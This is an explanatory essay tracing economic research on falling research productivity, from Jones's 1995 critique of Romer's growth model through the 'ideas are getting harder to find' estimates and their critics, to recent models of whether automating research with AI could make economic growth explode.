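# Falling research productivity as evidence on AI-driven growth: from Jones (1995) to models of automated research

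## Jones's 1995 finding: more researchers, no faster growth

Economists attribute most of the long-run rise in living standards to better technology, and most of the improvement in technology to research. AI systems that can do research could therefore matter a great deal for growth, since a company can copy software far faster than a university can train scientists. Whether many more AI researchers would speed up growth depends on how research effort turns into technology. The central evidence comes from 1995, when the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the United States had multiplied its research workforce since 1950 while its economy kept growing at about the same rate. Economists still disagree about why, but forecasters of AI-driven growth now use the equation Jones proposed as an explanation.

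### Romer's equation

Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a proxy for the level of technology. If a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year when its labour and capital together grow by 2 percent, its TFP has grown by roughly 1 percent.

In the theory, TFP depends on ideas, which economists call nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every factory in the world can use the same laptop design, for example, while a laptop serves one worker at a time. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this property. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers,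 but no second design. If it also doubles the engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte drive as a result, its output in megabytes triples, so doubling every input more than doubles output.

Romer then needed a rule for how fast new ideas arrive. He made the flow of new designs proportional to research effort and also to the stock of designs that already exist:

dA/dt = δ L A

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. Romer measured research effort by researchers' education and training rather than their number. Dividing both sides by A gives a technology growth rate of δL, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Economists call this prediction the scale effect, and the other leading research-based growth models of the time shared it.

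The model's growth result depends on multiplying by A, which assumes that an engineer with twice as much knowledge to draw on produces twice as many designs. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were. He also held the population and its skills fixed, so the research workforce in his model could not keep growing.

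### The test

Research workforces grow in practice, and Jones (1995) used that fact to test growth models in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Suppose a theory implies that a permanent change in some variable permanently changes the growth rate. If that variable has trended upward for decades, the growth rate should have trended too, unless something else cancelled the effect.

Jones imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The line overestimates 1987 income by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards. From 1950 to 1987, which leaves out the Depression and the war, it averaged 1.91 percent.

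The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. TFP growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany over these decades, and it fell in France and Japan.

In Romer's equation, the fivefold rise in American L means a fivefold rise in the growth rate, so an economy growing at 1.8 percent a year in 1950 should have reached about 9 percent by the late 1980s. Income would then double in eight years instead of 39.

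Growth rates are noisy, however, so the trend is less certain than the neat line suggests. Jones estimates that average growth was only about 0.1 points higher after 1950 than before 1929, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.69 to +1.88 points. That interval is wide enough to include a doubling of American growth. Jones can still reject the prediction of Romer's equation because it is much larger, a rise of 7.2 points from 1.8 to 9 percent. The 9 percent is the predicted rate at the end of the period, whereas the interval is for a difference between averages. But if research effort grew at a steady pace, the equation implies average growth of about 4.5 percent between 1950 and 1987, which is 2.7 points above the old rate and still outside the interval. At that rate, income per person would have risen about fivefold in those years, when in fact it doubled.

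Jones considered several ways to reconcile the theory with the data. Counting researchers in more than one country, because ideas cross borders, does not remove the upward trend, since research workforces grew in all four countries he examined and so did their total. When he allowed for research paying off slowly, he still found that the long-run response of TFP growth to research effort was zero or below. The remaining possibility is that some other force offset the growth in research, but it would have had to grow exponentially to keep pace. Jones granted that a steady, unexplained decline in productivity could save the theory and called the argument "intellectually unpleasant".

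### The replacement: ideas that get harder to find

The companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, offers a modified version of Romer's model. Firms still do research for profit. What changes is the equation for new ideas, the ideas production function, which in its general form is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. (Jones wrote φ for 1−β in 1995.)

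The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If ten laboratories race for the same result, nine of them add little, so the flow of ideas may rise less than proportionally with the number of researchers. With λ at 0.5, doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers.

The other exponent, β, measures how strongly past progress slows further proportional progress. When β is positive, ideas get harder to find, meaning that each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. If β is between 0 and 1, old discoveries still help new researchers, but less than Romer assumed. If β is exactly 1, a researcher adds the same absolute amount to A however much people already know, and that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, past discoveries make new ones harder even in absolute terms, as if the easy ones had gone first. Jones (2005) points out in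 *Growth and Ideas* that no individual researcher takes either effect into account, so a market may do too much research or too little.

To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by A:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

More research effort raises the top of the fraction, and progress itself raises the bottom. The growth rate holds steady only when the two rise equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Set these equal and rearrange:

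long-run growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

An economy growing at a different rate gradually moves towards this one. If research effort makes the top of the fraction grow faster than the bottom, technology grows faster, which makes the bottom grow faster too, until the growth rate settles. The ratio λ/β, written r, is called the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

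The postwar record now looks ordinary: a research workforce growing at a steady rate produces steady growth, and a workforce of constant size would produce growth that fades. The number of researchers has dropped out of the formula and only its growth rate remains. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research generates the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort expands, and as long as people do the research, that cannot outpace population growth forever. Subsidies for research do not change the long-run rate at all. (Machines that replace human researchers would remove the population limit, which is why the formula interests AI forecasters.)

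### Higher income or faster growth

The effect of adding researchers can be seen in an example with λ = 1 and β = 3, values close to later estimates for the whole US economy. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run. If the research workforce then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 3 percent a year, technology growth jumps to 2 percent. It then slows, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. By a formula in Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), growth has fallen halfway back to 1 percent after 14 years. In the long run, technology again grows by 1 percent a year, at a level 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have reached (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

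That is an effect on the level of income. Raising the growth rate for good would require the workforce to keep expanding faster, at 6 percent a year instead of 3 to get 2 percent growth. The same arithmetic applies to AI researchers. If a sudden influx of them multiplied research effort by ten once, growth would jump to 10 percent and fall halfway back within about three years, and technology would end up a little more than twice as high as before.

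Temporary growth effects can last a long time, however. With β at 0.2 instead of 3, and the same 1 percent long-run rate, the doubling in the example would take 203 years to fade halfway. Even at ordinary values of β, changes of this kind have produced most US growth. In a rough accounting of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s, Jones credits population growth with only 0.3 points. The rest came from a rising share of people in research (0.7), more education (0.5), less misallocation of talent and other resources (0.3) and more people in jobs (0.2), and none of these trends can continue forever. So a semi-endogenous economy can grow well above its long-run rate for decades, and the theory allows for AI to bring more such decades.

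### The rival reading

Other economists accepted Jones's facts and kept β at zero. Young (1995), in *Growth without scale effects*, started from the same mismatch between research and growth. The explanation that he and others developed is that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers spread out over more of them. Twice as many engineers working on twice as many products improve each product no faster than before. Models of this family go by the name Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In their simplest form:

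growth rate of A = δ (L/Q)^λ

where Q is the number of products. If Q rises in proportion to population, a growing research workforce leaves growth unchanged, as it did after 1950. Raising the share of the economy that goes into research, on the other hand, speeds up growth permanently. For AI the difference is large. On this theory a tenfold increase in research effort would raise the growth rate for good, provided the number of products did not rise tenfold as well.

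Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested semi-endogenous growth theory against Schumpeterian theory using US data from the early 1950s to 2000. The research workforce kept growing over this period, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds, a slowdown that Jones's comparison had not used. TFP growth showed no trend, although under semi-endogenous theory it should eventually have fallen along with the workforce's growth rate. Schumpeterian theory instead ties TFP growth to the share of output spent on research, which stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000.

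Two further tests supported the same conclusion. If Jones is right, the level of technology and the level of research effort should keep a stable long-run relation, but Ha and Howitt could not detect one with any of their three measures of research. Research relative to the size of the economy, which should be stable under the Schumpeterian theory, looked stable on all seven of their measures. They also fitted both theories to the early part of the data and forecast the rest. The semi-endogenous forecasts had almost twice the average error of the Schumpeterian ones, because they repeatedly showed a slowdown while productivity growth was picking up.

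Ha and Howitt's simple comparison of trends reverses when they leave out military and space research. The growth of the civilian research workforce no longer falls significantly, and civilian research rises as a share of GDP. They have a fair reason to include military research, since much of modern computing came out of it, and their other two tests give the same answer either way. But within the sample, neither theory fits the path of productivity much better than a straight line does. The forecasting test also ended before US productivity growth slowed, from about 2003. That timing counted against semi-endogenous theory, which had predicted a slowdown but expected it too early, though the slowdown that came may have had other causes.

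Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that rising education and research had kept the American economy far from its long-run path. If adjustment is that slow, fifty years of data might not show the long-run relation. Ha and Howitt concede this possibility and that none of their tests is decisive, but they reasonably add that nobody can check the long-run predictions of a theory with such long lags.

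Jones's main objection to the Schumpeterian models is that they work only under exact conditions. Jones (1998), in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, let the number of products grow slightly slower or faster than population. If it grows slower, research per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If it grows faster, research per product falls toward zero and long-run growth again depends on population growth. The Schumpeterian result therefore requires the number of products to be exactly proportional to population and β to be exactly zero. Ha and Howitt answer that two exact requirements make a theory easier to refute, and that theirs had passed the tests. Later studies have not settled the argument. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed the tests and found much support for the Schumpeterian side, but also limitations in every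 study.

National totals may be the wrong place to test the theories, because their predictions differ most clearly for a single product. If research is only spreading across more products, a constant number of people working on computer chips or corn should keep improving them at a constant percentage rate, whereas if ideas are getting harder to find, the percentage gains should shrink. Jones and three colleagues later set out to measure which of these happens.

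## Research productivity: what was measured and what is disputed

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied chips, crops, medicine and individual companies, and concluded that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. They define it as:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

This ratio is constant in Romer's equation, and constant for each product in the Schumpeterian models, so a falling ratio for corn or computer chips would be evidence against both.

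### Counting researchers by what they cost

The available data mostly record research spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues convert spending into an "effective" number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a company spends $10 million on research in a year when these men earn $100,000 on average, it counts as having 100 effective researchers, even if half the money went to equipment.

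Correcting research spending for inflation alone would make productivity seem to fall even if it were constant. Suppose Romer was right, and a fixed staff of 100 keeps technology growing at 2 percent a year. Their pay rises with the economy, so their employer spends more on them every year even after inflation. Growth per dollar would then fall, although the same 100 people were still producing 2 percent growth. Dividing spending by the wage removes this effect.

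### The cases

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) compared TFP growth across the whole US economy with investment in research, software, books, films and music. Effective research rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effective research, while slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2.

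Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. They treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same years the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The researcher count is based on the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. Other reasonable rules for what to include give declines between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel would give a 347-fold decline, because Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

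American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, effective research on better seeds rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, and the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 52. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, the fall is by a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3 percent a year on this wider measure.

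The medical results depend even more on the measure. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one, but it had been rising in the decade before 1985. If research effort includes all cancer publications, not only trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

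For companies listed on the stock market, Bloom and colleagues used sales growth as a stand-in for new ideas. Among the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research effort per company rose almost 4-fold and research productivity fell 9-fold. Sales are a poor measure of technology. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company shrank, but the decline is still at least 6-fold when the authors relax that rule.

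A defender of the Schumpeterian models could still argue that "corn" and "chips" are really many products, with constant research on each. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) list this possibility in their slides on the project. The company data make it less likely, because growth in the number of chip firms cannot explain a decline in research productivity within a single firm. But firms also add products. The cases are not a random sample either. The team considered solar panels, genome sequencing and lighting but dropped them because it could not measure the research behind them.

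### Falling productivity and β

Research productivity can fall quickly even where diminishing returns are weak. With λ = 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the ideas production function gives:

research productivity = δ / A^β

Each 1 percent improvement in technology therefore lowers research productivity by about β percent, so:

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

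For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent, so β is a little over 3. The published estimate is 3.1, compared with 3.4 in the working paper.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though each 1 percent improvement in chips added much less to the difficulty of further progress. The industry made so many improvements that these small effects added up to a larger decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

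The returns to research, r = λ/β, are then 1/0.2 = 5 for chips and 1/3.1 = 0.32 for the whole economy. Doubling cumulative research effort produces five doublings of chip density, a 32-fold improvement, but raises TFP by only 25 percent. The chip figure fits the record of Moore's Law. Research rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, which implies about 21 doublings of transistor counts, as many as Moore's Law produced in 43 years.

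| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | about 5% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chips (Moore's Law) | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton, seed research | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Listed companies, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

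The data constrain r more tightly than β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when research effort and technology both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, whatever the value of λ. If researchers duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.75, β for the US economy falls to about 2.3, but r is still 0.32. AI modellers therefore often start from r and work backwards. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, does this with an r of about 1.25 for software.

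Both numbers also depend on the units of technology. Suppose a chip with four times the transistors does only twice as much useful work. Measured by useful work, chips then improved by 17.5 percent a year, β is 0.4 and r is 2.5. Some of the gap between 5 and 0.32 may come from comparing transistors with TFP. But it does not all come from that: when Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the article's online appendix, measure the chip industry by its own TFP, they get a β of about 0.3, or an r of about 3. (Those estimates use slightly different wage series from the main article.)

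### Are researchers getting worse?

The expansion of research may have drawn in less talented researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Researchers' share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent over that period, mainly because many more people went to college.

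Bloom and colleagues thought they had dealt with this problem, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. Ekerdt and Wu point out that dividing spending by the average wage undoes the correction. If a laboratory replaces 100 researchers with 200 who are half as able and earn half as much, its spending and total research ability stay the same. But the average wage halves, so the calculation gives twice as many effective researchers, and research productivity appears to fall by half although ideas are no harder to find.

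The 49 percent comes from a model of who chooses research, fitted to earnings, because nobody has measured researchers' ability directly over these decades. People who had just moved into research, or were about to leave it, earned about 6 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that the last people to join are less able than the average. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) also report that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected roughly 40 percent fewer citations early in their careers than inventors who started in the 1980s. They acknowledge that new inventors may instead have more to learn before they can contribute. In that case, their lower output would itself be a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, and correcting for it would be a mistake.

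This criticism implies a lower β. Ekerdt and Wu count researchers instead of spending and start in 1960, which gives a β of 1.8 before any correction for ability. The correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times higher, which implies that β and r are both about 1. The same proportional correction would lower Bloom and colleagues' β from 3.1 to about 1.7 and raise their r from 0.32 to 0.6.

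Bloom and colleagues had acknowledged that a decline in graduates' average talent might affect their wage series. In the online appendix, they let the wage grow 1 percentage point faster each year, and β for the whole economy drops to 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of a wage gives 2.6. The estimate for chips stays at 0.2 either way. Both checks lower the economy-wide estimate, as Ekerdt and Wu propose, but by less. For AI, the lower figure seems better to use, because the millionth copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first.

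### Patents tell a different story

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas. They observe growth, and assume that ideas and growth rise and fall together. If regulation or weak competition slows growth, the method will report it as a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues also complain that the method can fit any data, since it allows a new β for every industry and period. (Different values for different industries are not a problem in themselves, as some semi-endogenous models have them.)

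Fort and colleagues instead measured ideas by patents, which they matched to census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. The number of patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did two measures of quality: citations by other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research budget by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent towards the end. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. This link did not weaken, but the growth that patents do not explain declined.

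These results point to a lower β, but how much lower depends on what a patent represents. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If a patent is an idea of that kind, and patents per researcher are not falling, then β is zero or negative. If a patent instead adds a fixed amount to A, then with λ = 1, patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as A grows whenever β is below 1. The patent data would then contradict a β of 3.1 but be consistent with 0.5. The growing response of patents to research budgets concerns λ rather than β, and a higher λ would also raise r.

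Patents are an uncertain measure of new ideas, however. Fort and colleagues note that they cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ones could be both more important for growth and harder to find. The steady link between patents and growth reduces this concern but does not remove it. Patent law and office practice also change, so a patent in 2015 may not represent the same amount of invention as one in 1980. Patenting has shifted between industries too. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, while the share held by firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66 percent. Some of the rise in breakthrough patents may therefore reflect the growth of computing rather than easier discovery in any given field. A text-based measure may even favour fast-growing fields like computing, because a patent there is followed by many others that could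 resemble it.

The patent data also start too late to cover most of the decline they are meant to explain. They begin in 1977, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, and only 1.7-fold from the 1980s to the 2000s.

Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They remark in the working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They also note that established companies may do more research to defend their market position, which would lower measured research productivity for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. The two teams agree that the same growth now takes more research, but disagree about why.

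### Harder to find or harder to sell

Karthik Tadepalli (2025), in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, argues that the problem arises after invention, when better products do not win enough buyers to raise productivity. Drawing on an earlier version of the work by Fort and colleagues, he notes that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, while the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. He connects this with research showing that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

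The seed example is a fair criticism of the crop data, which record what farmers harvested. It does not apply to Moore's Law, because the number of transistors on a new chip does not depend on how well the chip sells. The market value of patents would also fall if the typical patent had become less useful, so the fall does not clearly favour Tadepalli's explanation.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that research raised the productivity of US manufacturing firms by more in 2018 than in 1976, but that its results became obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. This would explain how research could pay off well for each firm while the whole economy gained little.

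If any of these accounts is right, β is below 3.1, and extra AI researchers would speed up growth more, and for longer, than the standard estimate implies. But their inventions would face the same obstacles in the market. A forecaster who lowers β for this reason should also lower δ to account for the obstacles that have already built up.

### A reason for a higher β

One problem with the data points the other way, because TFP growth includes gains that don't come from new ideas. Jones, for example, credits 0.3 percentage points of annual US income growth to better use of talent and other resources. Erdil and colleagues note that removing such gains leaves slower growth in ideas for the same research effort, which means a higher β and an r below 0.32. If 0.3 percentage points of the 1.5 percent annual TFP growth came from this source, r would fall by a fifth, to about 0.26.

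Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the data can settle the matter. They often found that no measure of research effort explained the path of technology significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. A ratio can be calculated for any two series that grow steadily, but it estimates r only if the research caused the growth.

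## When automated research would make the whole economy's growth explode

As long as β is positive and people do the research, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise. Better technology raises income, but people in richer countries do not have more children, so the extra income does not keep adding researchers. People do invest part of their income in machines, so the number of machines keeps growing as income rises. If machines could do research, better technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and the machines would find more ideas. Jones's equation would still hold, but research effort would grow with the economy instead of the population.

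### How strong the loop has to be

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models what such a loop could do by dividing the economy's work into tasks. People do each task until a machine can, and then it passes from labour to capital, both in research and in the production of goods.

A simplified version shows when growth accelerates. Suppose that

output = A K^α L^(1−α)

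where K is capital, L is a constant number of workers and α is about 0.4. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent at once. The economy invests some of the extra output, and once capital has caught up, both output and capital are 1/(1−α), or about 1.7, percent higher. If machines do a share f of research, research effort has then risen by 1.7f percent. Meanwhile the 1 percent improvement has made further progress harder by β percent. With the exponent λ for duplicated work included, the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty if:

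f × r / (1−α) > 1

With Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32, the left side is only 0.53 even when machines do all the research, so growth does not accelerate. Correcting for less able researchers gives an r of 0.6, at which full automation just reaches the threshold. If r is 1, machines need to do only 60 percent of research to reach it.

The result changes if machines also take over production. Once they do all of it, output is A × K, and any positive r is enough for an explosion, which a high β can only delay. Suppose machines do all the research and production, and their number starts out growing by 5 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, that growth rate takes about 41 years to double, then 20 years to double again, then 10. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, a pattern called hyperbolic growth, output in the model becomes infinite after about 82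 years, or after 40 years if β = 1. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must stop applying at some point before that date.

All this assumes that an economy can make up for a shortage of workers with enough capital. Aghion and colleagues warn that some tasks may be hard to replace. A restaurant with free, instant cooking can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1, as in the equation above, each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap the others become. When σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks whose productivity grows slowest, and those tasks limit total output. In that case, if people have to keep doing even a small fixed set of tasks, growth cannot explode, and in the long run it depends on how fast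 people get better at those tasks.

### Davidson's case for taking the loop seriously

Tom Davidson studied these models for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that by 2100 AI would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than today. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gave any reason to dismiss such a forecast.

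World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson explains this with a feedback loop in which more ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as incomes rose. That broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, with machines in place of people.

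The evidence for the old loop is suggestive. Davidson cites a comparison by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that were isolated from each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and data on ancient economies are very uncertain. Many economists think growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. A model of the loop by David Roodman, another of Davidson's colleagues, fits the long-run data well but fits the speed of growth around that time poorly. It also overpredicts growth since 1960, as one would expect if the loop had broken.

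Davidson puts about 75 percent probability on the semi-endogenous explanation of recent growth. This theory implies that economic growth will slow this century without advanced AI, because the United Nations expects population growth to fall. If AI can do most human work, the theory implies that economic growth will accelerate. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation is also plausible.

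Davidson also lists objections. Growth of 30 percent a year is far above any rate on record, and some critics see no sign of explosive growth even in a single sector. In the most thorough expert survey he found, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. This evidence is limited because the survey showed respondents only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI.

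The objection from diminishing returns to research has force if machines do only some of the work, but the example with β = 3.1 shows that it fails if they do all of it. Much therefore depends on the limits to automation. The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, was one of the reviewers and called the report balanced and thought-provoking in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. His later work, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), emphasises that hard-to-improve steps in research can hold back the rest.

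*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth. Its main argument in favour starts from Romer's point that doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output. Unlike the number of human workers, the number of AI workers could grow in step with output. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce might expand very quickly, and that automating much of the economy within a few years would itself cause a surge in output.

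They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, and they complain that many arguments against explosive growth lack numbers, though an objection can be right without them. Much like Davidson, they conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how tight the physical bottlenecks would be. In 2026, economists on both sides published quantitative models.

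### An explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to several kinds of research that speed each other up. The total amount of work AI can do depends on the quality of its software and the quality and number of its chips. If AI does a share f of software research, a 1 percent rise in this total raises research effort there by f percent and eventually improves software by f × r percent. The same happens with chips. AI in general research improves technology across the economy, and AI in production raises output directly, so both increase the money available for more chips.

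Adding these effects together gives the further increase in AI work that the first 1 percent leads to. If that is more than 1 percent, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. With Davidson and colleagues' numbers, the condition is:

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

Each word stands for the share of that work that AI does. Software research has an r of about 1, and chips have the r of 5 from Moore's Law. The 0.53 is 0.32 divided by 0.6, as in the simple model above. Production has a weight of 1 because a given percentage rise in output pays for the same percentage rise in the number of chips.

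If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the threshold is only 13 percent, since the four weights add up to 7.53. Automating 20 percent of hardware research alone would also be enough. Fully automating software research alone would bring the weighted sum of automated shares exactly to the threshold of 1, and fully automating general research alone would fall short.

Hardware makes up two-thirds of the total weight, so the 13 percent depends heavily on the 5. Measures of chip progress other than transistor counts give lower values:

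| r for hardware | Automation needed everywhere |
|---|---|
| 5 (transistor counts) | 13% |
| 3 (the chip industry's TFP) | 18% |
| 2.5 (if four times the transistors do twice the work) | 20% |
| 0.32 (the same as the whole economy) | 35% |
| 0 (chips stop improving) | 40% |

The hardware figure of 5 is also based on the years 1971 to 2014, and future improvements may take more research. But even the last row of the table is well short of full automation, so a lower figure would weaken the result but not overturn it.

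Meeting the condition does not mean growth would take off soon. If the sum is barely above 1, each round adds little, and growth might rise for decades before anyone noticed. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, their model reaches infinity within six years. The sum in that case is about 1.33, and hardware accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 above the threshold.

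### Weak links in American history

Charles Jones expects a much slower acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that even electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise the long-run US growth rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Even when a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, productivity is limited by the work people still have to do, such as deciding which matrix to invert.

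Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. They start with what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would raise output by about 2 percent. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is less than 1 percent. With σ still at 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under 20 percent. This gain is very sensitive to σ. It is 50 percent at 0.5, more than 200 percent at 0.75, and infinite at 1.

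There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower still. Computers' share of US business income also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what we would expect if cheap computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

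To see how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. They also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

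These estimates are fragile. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that research improves both machines and people, and that better machines take over more tasks. They set β = 3 and consider two scenarios. In one, automation continues as it has across American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

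| | Past trends continue | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of the loop (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

If past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been at today's growth rate. In that case, whether machines can eventually do every task or people must keep doing a few makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the computer scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. In May 2026, Jones presented revised figures in which growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent in 2040.

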